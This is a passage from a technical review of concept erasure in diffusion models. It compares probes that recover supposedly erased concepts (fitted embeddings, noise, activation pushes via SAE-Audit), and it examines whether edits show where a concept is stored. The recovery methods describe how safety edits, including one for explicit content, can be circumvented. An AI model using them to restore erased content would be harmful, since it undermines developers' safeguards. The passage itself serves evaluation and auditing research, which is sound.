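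Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods avoid a concept rather than destroy it. In their tests, the three edits that held up best against fitted embeddings did worst on unrelated concepts, scoring 52–60% accuracy against 75% for UCE. Some of the edits' apparent thoroughness may therefore be general damage to the model. Damage can't fully explain the result for gradient ascent, though, because the edited model still drew unrelated concepts about half the time and the target almost never.

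Some of the probes are weaker evidence than others. In the test with masked pictures, the classifier scored the whole image, including the part the model was given, so even the gradient-ascent model scored 61.7%, against 77.7% for the unedited model. A CLIP score for the filled-in region alone is fairer, and it ranks the models differently, with ESD-u (23.9) resembling the erased concept less than gradient ascent (24.8). The noise probe benefits from choosing the best of several attempts, and much of its effect on the ESD and UCE models is chance, since random sampling at a standard noise level already brought the concept back in 13–21% of their images. Lu and colleagues also sketch a proof that noise gives the edited model a positive probability of drawing the concept, but it assumes that weak traces of the concept remain, so it can't show that they do.

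They also tracked what the model drew in place of the concept as an edit grew stronger. They expected a destructive edit to settle on one nearby alternative, as in the town hall example, and an avoiding edit to produce varied pictures like those from an empty prompt. Gradient ascent and task vectors settled on one alternative, while the ESD models produced varied pictures. But the researchers concede that an avoiding edit can also produce a consistent alternative. In the example, this happens if the prompt still favours town halls. UCE maps the concept to a replacement that the developers choose, so consistent pictures after a UCE edit are weak evidence that the concept was destroyed.

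Fitted embeddings were the strongest probe on average, but no single probe found everything. In some cases, extra noise made the model generate a church again when both searches for an input had failed. The published version, *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025), adds a probe in which a separate classifier guides the generation towards the concept.

### An audit inside the network

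All of these probes test an edit by the pictures the edited model produces. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one behind OrthoEraser) connects the pictures to particular changes in the network's activations. Its method, SAE-Audit, needs both the original and the edited model and doesn't change the weights of either.

The audit starts with matched prompts that differ only in the target, such as "a photo of a cat on a busy city sidewalk" and the same prompt with "dog". Each concept has 20 pairs, grouped into five kinds of scene, and the researchers ran each pair from ten random starts. They used three kinds of scene to find the relevant features, one to choose the strength of the intervention, and one for the final test. A case counted only if the original model drew a cat for the cat prompt and none for the dog prompt, and the edited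 model drew no cat for the cat prompt.

In 21% of the 15,600 candidates, the original model behaved as required but the edited model still drew the concept, so this filter removed them. Of the 78 combinations of concept and erasure method, 11 had too few valid cases to test. Seven of those involved SPEED, which barely erased most of the styles and characters. SAE-Audit therefore measures how well suppression holds up in the cases where it had worked.

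Next, the researchers picked three of the U-Net's 38 blocks and trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the kind of network OrthoEraser uses, for each. They trained the SAEs only on the original model's activations, so they can describe both the original and edited models with the same dictionary of features and compare them feature by feature.

For each feature they computed the average difference in activity between cat and dog prompts. Write $\mu_N$ for this difference in the original model, $s$ for how much it varies across prompts and random starts, and $\mu_E$ for the average difference in the edited model. The ranking is

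$$\text{score}=A(1-R),\qquad A=\frac{|\mu_N|}{s},\qquad R=\frac{\mu_E}{\mu_N}\ \text{limited to the range 0 to 1}$$

$A$ is large if the feature reliably separates cats from dogs, and $R$ is the share of that separation that remains after the edit. Suppose one feature has a difference of 2 in the original model, with a spread of 0.5, and a difference of 0.2 after the edit. Its $A$ is 4 and its $R$ is 0.1, so it scores 4 × 0.9 = 3.6. Another feature has a difference of 3 in the original model, with the same spread, and a difference of 2.7 after the edit. It separates cats from dogs better, but it scores only 6 × 0.1 = 0.6 because the edit barely changed it. The audit keeps the ten highest-scoring features in each block, 30 in all.

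The intervention is a push along those features. The researchers convert the original model's cat-minus-dog differences on the chosen features back into a direction $d$ in activation space, and add it to the edited model's activation $h$ while it draws:

$$h'=h+\alpha d$$

The push was the same at every image location, denoising step and prompt, and its strength $\alpha$ was fixed before the final test. A control push was equally strong but had the same values shuffled onto other, randomly chosen features. A combination counted as recovered if a detector found the concept at least 20 percentage points more often with the real push than with the control, and the difference was statistically significant.

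### How often the push brought a concept back

The experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to test six erasure methods on thirteen concepts: four objects, four styles, four characters or logos, and one category of explicit content. SDErasure fine-tunes the cross-attention layers here. The table shows how often the detector found the objects and styles after the push. A dash means there were too few valid cases.

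| Concept | Original model | ESD-x | ESD-u | UCE | SPEED | MACE | SDErasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 100% | 74% | 10% | 76% | 72% | 62% | 81% |
| Bicycle | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | – | 100% | 81% |
| Truck | 100% | 96% | 79% | 62% | 71% | 34% | 80% |
| Fire hydrant | 100% | 69% | 18% | 92% | 100% | 56% | 69% |
| Van Gogh | 68% | 12% | 0% | 15% | – | – | – |
| Monet | 47% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
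| Seurat | 84% | 94% | 55% | 78% | – | 91% | 81% |
| Kirchner | 89% | 5% | 0% | 6% | – | 6% | 15% |

Random pushes brought back these concepts in at most 9% of images, apart from bicycles (44%) and Seurat's style (14%) after SDErasure. After UCE, the random push never produced a cat or a bicycle. Objects therefore returned readily under the non-random push, and Seurat's was the only style that did. Characters and logos mostly did not return, although after UCE the non-random push brought back Spider-Man in 55% of images and Pikachu in none.

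The table makes the method look better than it is, because each cell shows the better of two results. Shi and colleagues used two rules to choose the three blocks. One compares the concept's effect on a block with how much that effect varies between prompts, and the other compares the effect with the usual size of the block's activations. The first rule recovered 22 of the 67 tested combinations, the second recovered 37, and at least one rule recovered 40. After UCE, the first rule brought back cats in 76% of images and the second in 68%, but the second did better on bicycles (100% against 24%), trucks (62% against 0%) and Seurat (78% against 6%). The researchers chose the better result after seeing how both rules did on the test scenes, which tends to overstate how well either rule would do on new ones.

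A cleaner experiment gave a much lower figure. Shi and colleagues rebuilt the test of cats after UCE from public weights, fixed every setting in advance, generated images for six new kinds of scene and kept every case. The detector found a cat in 7 of 48 images with the real push and in none with the random push. By the same standard, the original model produced a cat in 21 of 48, so the real push restored about a third of the original rate. The gain of 15 percentage points was too small to count as a recovery under the main experiments' rule. In a small trial on FLUX.1-schnell, a newer model, with English springers as the target, the counts were 11 of 48 with the real push and 8 of 48 with the random push.

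The zeros for Monet don't mean that his style is gone. Pushing activations along the average difference between Monet and neutral prompts, without an SAE, brought the style back in 88% of images after ESD-u. The figure for the original model was only 47%, so the detector was probably responding to exaggerated brushwork. This simpler method passed the recovery test in 9 of the 14 combinations involving Van Gogh, Monet or Kirchner, while the SAE features passed in none. Fitted embeddings did better still, bringing the concept back in 66% of images on average across all 67 combinations, though they had the advantage of learning from 25 pictures of the concept.

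### Textures and parts

A detector can give a picture a high score even when the picture contains only part of a concept. The clearest case is the 100% figures for bicycles, where every test prompt asked for a person with a bicycle. When Shi and colleagues used the same detector to look for people, it found a person in at least 99% of the pictures from the original and edited models. With the push that produced the 100% figures, it found a person in only 1%, and repeated bicycle frames filled the image.

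Seurat, who painted in small dots of colour, is a similar case. The detector had to choose between 40 artists and a few general labels. When Shi and colleagues added the label "a pointillist painting", the success rate after UCE fell from 78% to 22%, while the rate for the original model's Seurat pictures stayed at 89%. The push had restored the dots more than anything specific to Seurat.

Images that fell just short of the threshold show the same thing. Some had cat fur spread across the frame but no cat, and others had box-shaped buildings where the prompt asked for a truck. Some of the Van Gogh images were nearly uniform orange, and the style classifier rated them as his because they resembled its other options even less. A push that is identical at every location can easily add a texture, but it doesn't specify where the head or legs should go. The network has to arrange those itself,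 so a whole cat in the right setting is better evidence about the network than fur is.

In the test of cats after UCE, three people judged 20 images from each condition. They recognised a cat in 12 of the images with the real push, 2 with the random push and 18 from the original model. Most of the judges also agreed that the rest of the scene matched the prompt in 10 of the 12 images with the real push, and in 1 with the random push. This is a small sample of one concept and one erasure method, but it shows that some hits are whole cats rather than textures.

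### Survived or supplied?

The push is the original model's own response to cats. When it makes the edited model draw a cat, the edited model may still have had what it needed and lacked only a strong enough signal to use it, or the push may have supplied the missing information. Shi and colleagues leave this open, and several of their other experiments bear on it.

The researchers applied an early version of the cat push, built for an ESD-x model, to prompts that asked for dogs. A cat appeared in 29 of 40 images, compared with 2 without the push and 3 with a random one. On prompts for trucks, a cat appeared in 5 of 40. The push can therefore add a cat that the prompt didn't ask for. When the researchers zeroed the edited model's own activity on the chosen features and added nothing from the original model, no cats returned, so the effect depends on the values imported from the original.

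The choice of features also matters. Under the first rule for choosing blocks, pushing along features that the edit had weakened brought the concept back in 22% of images on average, compared with 4% for features it had left intact. We would expect this difference under either explanation, because the edited model already responds normally on the intact features, so pushing along them adds nothing it lacks.

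The list of weakened features is not fully reliable. Each model normally follows its own path from noise to picture, so the two models' activations differ partly because they are processing different half-finished images. Shi and colleagues repeated the comparison after erasure with UCE, this time giving both models identical inputs. The edited model still responded more weakly to cats, but only 8 of the 30 selected features were the same. In another test, they pushed features by equal amounts. Features selected by the scoring rule of SAeUron, an erasure method based on SAEs, brought back cats in 21 of 48 images, against 8 for the weakened features. SAeUron's rule measures how specific a feature is to the concept, regardless of whether an edit weakened it.

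The SAE's dictionary can itself carry information about the erased concept. In a variant of the method, passing the edited model's activations through the SAE and back, without any push, made cats reappear in 16–34% of images. The main audit avoids this by adding back whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct.

UCE changes only the key and value matrices, so the rest of the U-Net is identical to the original. If someone replaced the output of every edited layer with the original model's output, the two models would draw exactly the same picture. We therefore know without any experiment that the unedited layers can still turn the right activations into a cat. In SAE-Audit, one fixed direction in each of three blocks was enough to produce a cat in 76% of the test images, while copying the original model's complete activations at those blocks produced one in 92%.

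ESD-u is a more informative case because it changes the layers that draw the image. After ESD-u, the push brought back trucks in 79% of images, but cats in only 10% and fire hydrants in 18%. After UCE, it brought back cats in 76% and fire hydrants in 92%. The low rate for cats is consistent with ESD-u having damaged some of what the network needs to draw them, but the push might also have failed because it was a poor match for the edited layers.

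*TINA+* shows that a probe can appear to find a concept in a model that never learned it. The paper tested an earlier version of its probe, which works backwards from a picture to the noise that would produce it, on a U-Net with random weights, and a classifier still recognised Van Gogh's style in 60% of the results. Without this control, similar results from an erased model would have looked like surviving knowledge. Adding a constraint that keeps the path close to normal diffusion cut the figure for the random U-Net to 0%.

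### What a sound test needs

A random network is the easiest baseline to beat, because it has never learned to draw anything. None of these studies includes the stronger baseline already suggested for garbage trucks, a model trained in the same way on the same pictures except those of the concept.

Suppose a fitted embedding produces churches in 70% of images from an edited model and 90% from the original. If it also produces them in 50% of images from a model never trained on churches, the edited model is halfway between that baseline and the original, since (70 − 50)/(90 − 50) = 0.5. If the baseline is 5%, the edited model is 76% of the way to the original. Without the baseline, we can't tell these cases apart. The calculation assumes that the success rate rises linearly with how much of the concept remains in the model, which it probably doesn't, but the result is a better guide than the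 70% alone.

The baseline has to be trained from scratch, which is expensive at the scale of Stable Diffusion, so the researchers would have to use a smaller model. They would also need a concept that they can filter out reliably, and churches would be a poor choice because they appear in the background of many photographs. Filtering can also miss a lot. Stable Diffusion 2.0 still produced explicit images even though its training data had been filtered to remove them.

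How much the baseline matters depends on what the probe supplies:

| Probe | What it gives the edited model |
|---|---|
| Prompt that names or describes the concept | Only the words |
| Extra noise | Nothing about the concept, though CLIP picks the best of several attempts |
| Fitted embedding | A vector learned from pictures of the concept |
| Picture that the original model started | The early steps of a picture of the concept |
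| Classifier guidance | The classifier's knowledge of the concept |
| SAE push | The original model's average response to the concept |
| Working backwards from a picture | A starting point computed from a complete picture of the concept |
| Short retraining | Pictures of the concept and new weights |

The baseline matters most when a test retrains the model, as *Erased or Dormant?* does. Any capable model can learn a new object from a few pictures, so the useful measurement is how much faster the edited model learns churches than a model that never knew them. The baseline hardly matters for an ordinary prompt, because a model that draws a church when someone types "a place where people hear Mass" must already have been able to draw one.

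The SAE push never brought back Monet's style, although other probes could, so a failed probe doesn't show that a concept is gone. Researchers could test whether a probe detects a concept that is certainly there by blocking only the artist's name in the prompt and leaving the U-Net untouched, with everything it learned about Monet. If the probe couldn't bring his style back even in that model, its failure on an erased model would be no evidence that the erasure worked.

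The test also has to cover more than one word. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that a model with "vehicle" erased should also stop drawing cars, including when the prompt specifies their colour, and that the usual evaluations check only the target. Its benchmark, SEE, also measures damage to neighbouring concepts. A sound test needs to measure both erasure and damage, since an edit can make every probe fail by breaking the model. Judges need to look for the whole object in the scene the prompt describes. Researchers need to fix the probe before they see the test images and give the baseline model the same number of attempts.

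## Whether a successful edit shows where a concept is stored

UCE changes only the key and value matrices, and afterwards a prompt that names a church rarely produces one. This doesn't show that the model stored its knowledge of churches in those matrices, because an edit can remove a concept from the pictures without changing the part of the model that draws it.

*Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) introduces Diff-QuickFix, a method that edits one matrix in the first layer of the text encoder. After the edit, the model no longer generates images in Van Gogh's style when a prompt names him. But the edit leaves the U-Net unchanged, so it can't have removed any information about his brushwork stored there, and putting the original encoder back would restore the style exactly.

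### Causal tracing

Basu and colleagues chose that matrix by causal tracing, which researchers had already used to look for stored facts in language models. It compares three runs of the same prompt. In the clean run, the model draws the picture normally. In the corrupted run, the researchers add random noise to the token embeddings of the subject, such as "Van Gogh", so the picture no longer matches the prompt. The restored run repeats the corrupted one, but with one layer's activations copied from the clean run at every denoising step. If the style comes back, they call that layer causal. They judged this by the CLIP score between the picture and the original prompt, with a cut-off based on people's ratings.

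They traced 70 layers of the U-Net and all 12 blocks of the text encoder, using prompts about objects, styles, colours and actions. In the text encoder, only the first self-attention layer mattered, at the last token of the subject. In the U-Net, many layers could each bring the attribute back on their own, and the set of layers differed by attribute. For example, the first self-attention layer mattered for style but not for objects. Most cross-attention layers made no difference.

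That last result is compatible with UCE and CURE, which erase concepts by editing cross-attention alone, because the tests differ. Suppose each of the 16 cross-attention layers supplies a sixteenth of what makes a picture a church. Restoring one layer brings back only a sixteenth, which isn't enough for a church, so tracing finds no causal layer among them. Editing all 16 removes everything they supply, but neither test measures where the knowledge is stored.

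Causal tracing can also make a layer look more important than it is, because the copied activations carry information about the subject. Copying the output of the U-Net's last layer would reproduce the clean picture for any prompt, but that wouldn't mean the last layer stores every concept. Basu and colleagues saw a related effect when they added noise to the whole text embedding. Restoring certain U-Net layers still brought the picture close to the original, so those layers could bypass the text.

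The best evidence from Diff-QuickFix that location matters comes from repeating the edit in other layers. The method uses a least-squares formula much like UCE's, and it worked in the text encoder's first self-attention layer but had almost no effect in any of the other eleven. Few later studies include this control. However, the formula changes only what a layer adds at the last subject token. By the second layer, information about the concept may have spread to other tokens, where this edit can't change it. The failures therefore show only that this edit doesn't work in later layers, and a different edit might.

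### Swapping the prompt in a few layers

In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) again found a single causal layer in the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1, but not in the newer Stable Diffusion XL, which uses two CLIP encoders, or DeepFloyd, which uses T5. Only about 5% of the U-Net layers in Stable Diffusion XL were causal, and none in DeepFloyd were strongly causal.

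The same researchers proposed another method, LocoGen, which changes the prompt that some layers receive instead of corrupting anything. Most cross-attention layers receive the full prompt, such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh", while a few adjacent layers receive a prompt without the style, such as "a painting". If the picture loses the style, those layers control the style. The researchers slide this window of layers along the network, keep the position with the largest effect, and look for the smallest window that still removes the style.

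In Stable Diffusion 1.5, two of the 16 cross-attention layers were enough to control a style or an object, starting at layer 8 for style and layer 6 for objects. In Stable Diffusion XL, three of the 70 cross-attention layers controlled style and five controlled objects. DeepFloyd had no general location for style, because the position depended on the prompt. The position was layer 12 for Van Gogh's style and layer 16 for Monet's.

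The researchers reported that human evaluators confirmed the effect in 92.58% of cases, but this figure counts any rating above 1 on a 1 to 5 scale, where 1 means no change. For styles, the evaluators gave a 4 or 5 in only 37.5% of cases and a 5 in 13.9%. The chosen layers clearly influence style, but replacing the prompt they receive usually leaves some of the original style in the picture.

LocoEdit, the companion method, applies a closed-form edit only to the chosen layers. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 it performed about as well as earlier methods on styles and slightly worse on objects, where it tended to change only some of an object's features. In some examples it gave better pictures than editing every cross-attention layer. The researchers didn't compare it with editing other pairs of layers.

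Basu and colleagues sometimes call the chosen layers "controlling layers" and sometimes say that knowledge is localised in them. Their experiment supports only the first description. LocoGen tests only cross-attention layers, so it can't show whether a self-attention layer holds part of a style. It also changes a layer's input rather than its weights, which tests whether the layer passes on the instruction to paint like Van Gogh, not whether it stores the style.

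OpenJourney, a model fine-tuned on Midjourney images, had the same control layers as Stable Diffusion 1.5. The researchers concluded that the positions of these layers depend more on a model's architecture than on its training data. That would be surprising if the layers stored learned knowledge, but less so if they were a route for information through the network. The evidence is limited because fine-tuning may have left most of the original model's structure in place.

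### Localisation in diffusion transformers

Diffusion transformers replace the U-Net with a stack of similar blocks. Some of these models, such as PixArt-α and SANA, still have separate cross-attention layers. FLUX instead keeps the text in a parallel branch, and the text and image tokens attend to each other and change together from block to block. LocoGen relies on every layer receiving the same text embeddings, so it doesn't apply directly to FLUX.

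Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, rank the blocks by how much each one adds to the image in response to particular words. For text token $j$ and image location $i$, the contribution of a block is

$$\text{cont}_{i,j}=\Big\|\sum_{h}\text{attn}^h_{i,j}\,v^h_jW^h_o\Big\|$$

The sum runs over the block's attention heads, which each compute attention separately, in parallel. $\text{attn}^h_{i,j}$ is the proportion of attention that location $i$ gives to the token in head $h$, $v^h_j$ is the token's value vector, and $W^h_o$ maps the head's output back into the block. The researchers average this over image locations, prompts and random starts, then select the highest-scoring blocks. To check the choice, they feed those blocks a neutral prompt, as LocoGen does. For FLUX, they run the model on both prompts and overwrite the text branch in the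 chosen blocks.

Some concepts appeared more concentrated than others, and this also varied by model. In PixArt-α, which has 28 blocks, replacing the prompt in four blocks removed the recognisable style of about 80% of artists, but removing Van Gogh's style took about 12. Simple, abstract styles tended to require fewer blocks than detailed ones. In FLUX, copyrighted characters were concentrated in a few blocks, while animals were spread across more.

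Zarei and colleagues then erased 30 artists' styles from PixArt-α, one at a time, by fine-tuning only five of its 28 blocks. This removed the styles about as well as fine-tuning the whole model, preserved other styles better, ran 15–20% faster and used about 30% less memory. The method is useful for editing, but its results leave the same gap in the evidence for location as LocoEdit's do, because the researchers compared the five blocks with all 28 and not with five others. They also didn't test erasure on FLUX, the only one of the three models without separate cross-attention.

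Another of their experiments suggests that the chosen blocks aren't unique. They tested every run of six consecutive blocks in PixArt-α and compared the best run with the six blocks that their ranking chose. Swapping the prompt in the best run lowered the style-similarity score by 0.081, compared with 0.070 for the ranked blocks. They reasonably present this as evidence that the fast ranking method nearly matches the slow brute-force search. But the ranking was meant to find the blocks that contribute most, and the best consecutive run did slightly better.

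*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* adapts LocoEdit to FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5. The researchers set the key and value outputs to zero in three consecutive layers at a time, using 100 random everyday captions, and edited the three layers where this lowered the CLIP score most. These were layers 1–3 in FLUX and 18–20 in Stable Diffusion 3.5. The captions were unrelated to the concepts to erase, so this procedure finds where the text matters most in general and can't locate any particular concept.

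Edits designed for U-Nets often work only partly in models like FLUX. *EraseAnything++* (2026) attributes the "concept residue" in FLUX to its lack of cross-attention layers. Editing the text encoder can still help. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) describes an edit to a CLIP text encoder. Swapping the edited encoder into FLUX cut explicit images by nearly half, without any change to FLUX's own weights. FLUX also encodes the prompt with T5, which this edit doesn't change, and that may be why the rest remained. Diff-QuickFix had only a limited effect on FLUX, which fits the 2024 finding that the single causal layer it targets appears only in models that use a single CLIP model as their only text encoder.

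### Neurons or sparse features

Researchers have also tried to locate concepts in units smaller than layers, such as neurons, which here means single entries of an activation. Basu and colleagues (2024) ranked the neurons in the controlling layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 by how differently they responded to prompts with and without an artist's name. Switching off 50 or 100 of the 1,280 neurons weakened the style, but image quality fell as more were switched off. The researchers suggest this is because the same neurons also carry other visual attributes.

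Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Acupuncturist*, argue that this is a general problem, because one neuron typically responds to several unrelated concepts and switching it off damages all of them. They instead work with the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), each of which combines many neurons.

The method uses existing sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for four cross-attention blocks. It scores each feature by its share of the block's total activity on prompts about the concept, minus its share on other prompts. It then targets the block with the highest-scoring feature and keeps the features in that block that score at least a fifth as high. Finally, it reverses those features' activity, converts the result into corrected outputs for the block, and fine-tunes only that block until it produces the corrected outputs without the SAE.

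The table shows the share of images in which a classifier no longer found the concept. It includes ConceptPrune, which removes individual weights, for comparison. SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL, generated its images in four denoising steps.

| Model and edit | Church | Parachute | Van Gogh |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Turbo, unedited | 0.8% | 2.0% | 7.7% |
| SDXL-Turbo, ConceptPrune | 21.6% | 21.2% | 66.1% |
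| SDXL-Turbo, Concept Acupuncturist | 70.4% | 46.0% | 62.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, ConceptPrune | 28.0% | 26.0% | 81.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, Concept Acupuncturist | 96.0% | 98.0% | 91.6% |

The feature-based edit erased objects much better than ConceptPrune, but the evidence that it is more precise is mixed. On SDXL-Turbo, it changed unrelated images less for all three concepts. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it changed them less for Van Gogh, about as much for church and more for parachute. The two methods also edit different layers in different ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from editing features instead of neurons. Much of the argument against neurons comes from earlier interpretability research.

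Features don't give a concept a single location either. Suppressing any one of the five most active features for "church" failed to remove churches from the pictures. Xiahou and colleagues also chose among only four blocks, and their ablations vary the strength of the edit but not the block, so we don't know how well the same fine-tuning would have worked in one of the other three.

### When random places work as well

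That missing comparison mattered a great deal in a language model. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) examines how strong the evidence was for a well-known result that appeared to locate truthfulness in a few attention heads.

Wang and Veitch tested Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads (32 layers of 32), on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. Following the original study, they trained a simple classifier on each head's activations to tell true answers from false ones, and selected the 16 heads where it was most accurate. They edited each selected head by adding the average difference between its activations for true and false answers, which made the model's answers more truthful. Editing these heads worked far better than editing 16 random sets of 16 heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). Most researchers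 would have accepted that as good evidence of where truthfulness is stored.

But the heads and the edit came from the same activations. A head where true and false answers are hard to tell apart gives a noisy direction, so the edit there will be poor even if a better one exists. To remove this advantage, Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit at each place. They trained the model to prefer true answers to false ones, while allowing the training to change only the chosen heads. In a layer whose heads output $o$, the edit adds

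$$\langle a,o\rangle\,Wb$$

to the model's running state. $W$ is the layer's existing output matrix, and training adjusts $a$ and $b$. The vector $b$ is zero for every head outside the chosen set, which confines the edit to those heads.

With the best edit, the 16 selected heads made the model about as truthful and informative as training all the heads. The random sets were often just as good, including sets that had failed before. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five each matched the full training alone. None of the five had stood out in the original search.

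A successful edit at one head is only weak evidence that the head stores truthfulness. As a rough illustration, suppose that exactly one of the 1,024 heads stores it, and that the best edit always works there and also works at 5 in 24 of the others. About 214 heads would then pass the test, so a success at one head would raise the chance that it stores truthfulness from 1 in 1,024 to about 1 in 214.

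The selected heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, which measure the probabilities the model gives to fixed answers. Wang and Veitch suggest that the heads might have a special role in what the model "knows" but not in what it writes, though they don't regard this as firm evidence. Their experiment covers only one model and one behaviour, truthfulness. A narrow concept such as "church" might be stored in a more specific place than such a broad behaviour.

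### The matching test for diffusion models

Applying this result to diffusion models is a plausible inference, because a U-Net also passes features from layer to layer, so a change in one layer can affect all later ones. A similar inference has already failed in Stable Diffusion 1.4, though for memorised training images rather than concepts. *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located* (2024) reports that pruning a small set of weights stopped the model from copying such images, and that different groups of prompts led to nearly the same weights. *Finding NeMo* (2024) traced the copying to individual neurons.

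Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Finding DoRI*, tested both pruning methods. The unedited model reproduced 98% of the memorised images. After pruning, the original prompts reproduced 20% with one method and none with the other, but embeddings fitted to reproduce the images still reproduced 99% and 72% respectively. Fitting embeddings in the same way reproduced almost none of the images that the model hadn't memorised, so the embeddings alone weren't supplying the pictures. The two methods also picked inconsistent weights for the same image. The location was therefore repeatable across prompts but depended on the method, and the model could still produce most of the images after those weights were pruned.

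To run the matching test for concepts, researchers would first choose a place in the usual way, such as LocoGen's two layers for style. They would train the best edit they could within it, using one objective that rewards both erasing the concept and preserving others. They would then train edits the same way in random places of the same size, and one across the whole model to show the best achievable result. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has only 120 possible pairs of cross-attention layers, so researchers could test them all. There are 98,280 ways to choose five blocks out of 28, so there they would have to sample. If the chosen blocks were no better than random ones, they would still beat all of 19 random sets one time in 20.

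Published controls do not meet this standard. For example, the random push in SAE-Audit moved the same values onto other features without optimising them, so it resembles Wang and Veitch's first comparison, which was misleading.

Random subspaces need more care, because erasing one embedding is too easy. Let $c$ be the text embedding of "church", $c^*$ its replacement, and $r$ any direction that isn't perpendicular to $c$. The weight change

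$$\Delta W=W(c^*-c)\,\frac{r^T}{r^Tc}$$

sends "church" exactly to its replacement, however arbitrary $r$ is. In the three-dimensional example, the direction (0, 1, 0) moves the church prompt at (2, 1, 0) all the way and leaves the barn at (1, 0, 4) where it was. But it moves the castle at (2, 2, 1) twice as far as the church. The direction (8, −7, −2) erases the church equally well and moves neither of the others. A subspace therefore can't earn credit for erasure alone. It has to beat random subspaces at erasing the concept for a given amount of damage to everything else.

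If editing LocoGen's two layers removed a style better than editing any other pair of cross-attention layers, that would only show that they are the best place in cross-attention to remove it. The U-Net's other layers could still hold most of what the model needs to paint in that style.

### Control point and storage place

Developers of cross-attention edits can reasonably reply that they don't need to know where a concept is stored. In the older models, text reaches the image network mainly through cross-attention, so an edit that blocks the word "church" there will work for prompts that name churches, wherever the model stores its knowledge of how to draw one.

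If these edits work by cutting the route from the prompt to the concept, they would succeed whether or not the concept is stored in the edited weights, so their success isn't evidence of where it is stored. The concept should also return when something other than the prompt supplies it, as it often did in Lu and colleagues' tests of UCE when the original model ran the early denoising steps.

The two ideas need different evidence:

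| | Control point | Storage place |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Changing this part changes whether the concept appears | The model's ability to draw the concept depends on this part |
| Suitable test | Edit the part and compare with equally good edits elsewhere | Disable the part and check every other way of reaching the concept |
| Who needs it | A developer whose users can only type prompts | An auditor, or a developer who releases the weights |

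Wang and Veitch describe a similar range of claims. The weaker claim is that an edit at a given place can change the behaviour, which a successful edit proves by definition. The stronger claim is that the place is unique or at least necessary, and someone would need to establish this before monitoring a behaviour by watching a few attention heads. TRACER's readable mark in the weight change belongs with the weaker claim, since it identifies the target of an edit wherever the developers made it.

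Conversely, knowing where a model stores something doesn't settle where to edit. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) reports experiments on language models in which researchers could accurately identify the parameters where they had injected knowledge, but this didn't predict the better place to intervene. The best choice depended on the training objective and the kind of fact. The paper still treats location as useful, but not enough to choose an edit by itself.

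That experiment was possible only because the researchers knew the true location. *LACUNA* (2026) describes a testbed in which researchers plant knowledge in chosen parameters of a language model and then check whether unlearning methods target them. Zarei and colleagues name the lack of such a benchmark as a limitation of their work on diffusion transformers. For images, researchers could teach a model an invented object by training only two chosen layers, then test whether causal tracing, LocoGen and attention contribution point to those layers. A method that failed this test would be hard to trust on anything else, but one that passed could still fail on churches, because planted knowledge might be more compact than what a model learns from millions of pictures.
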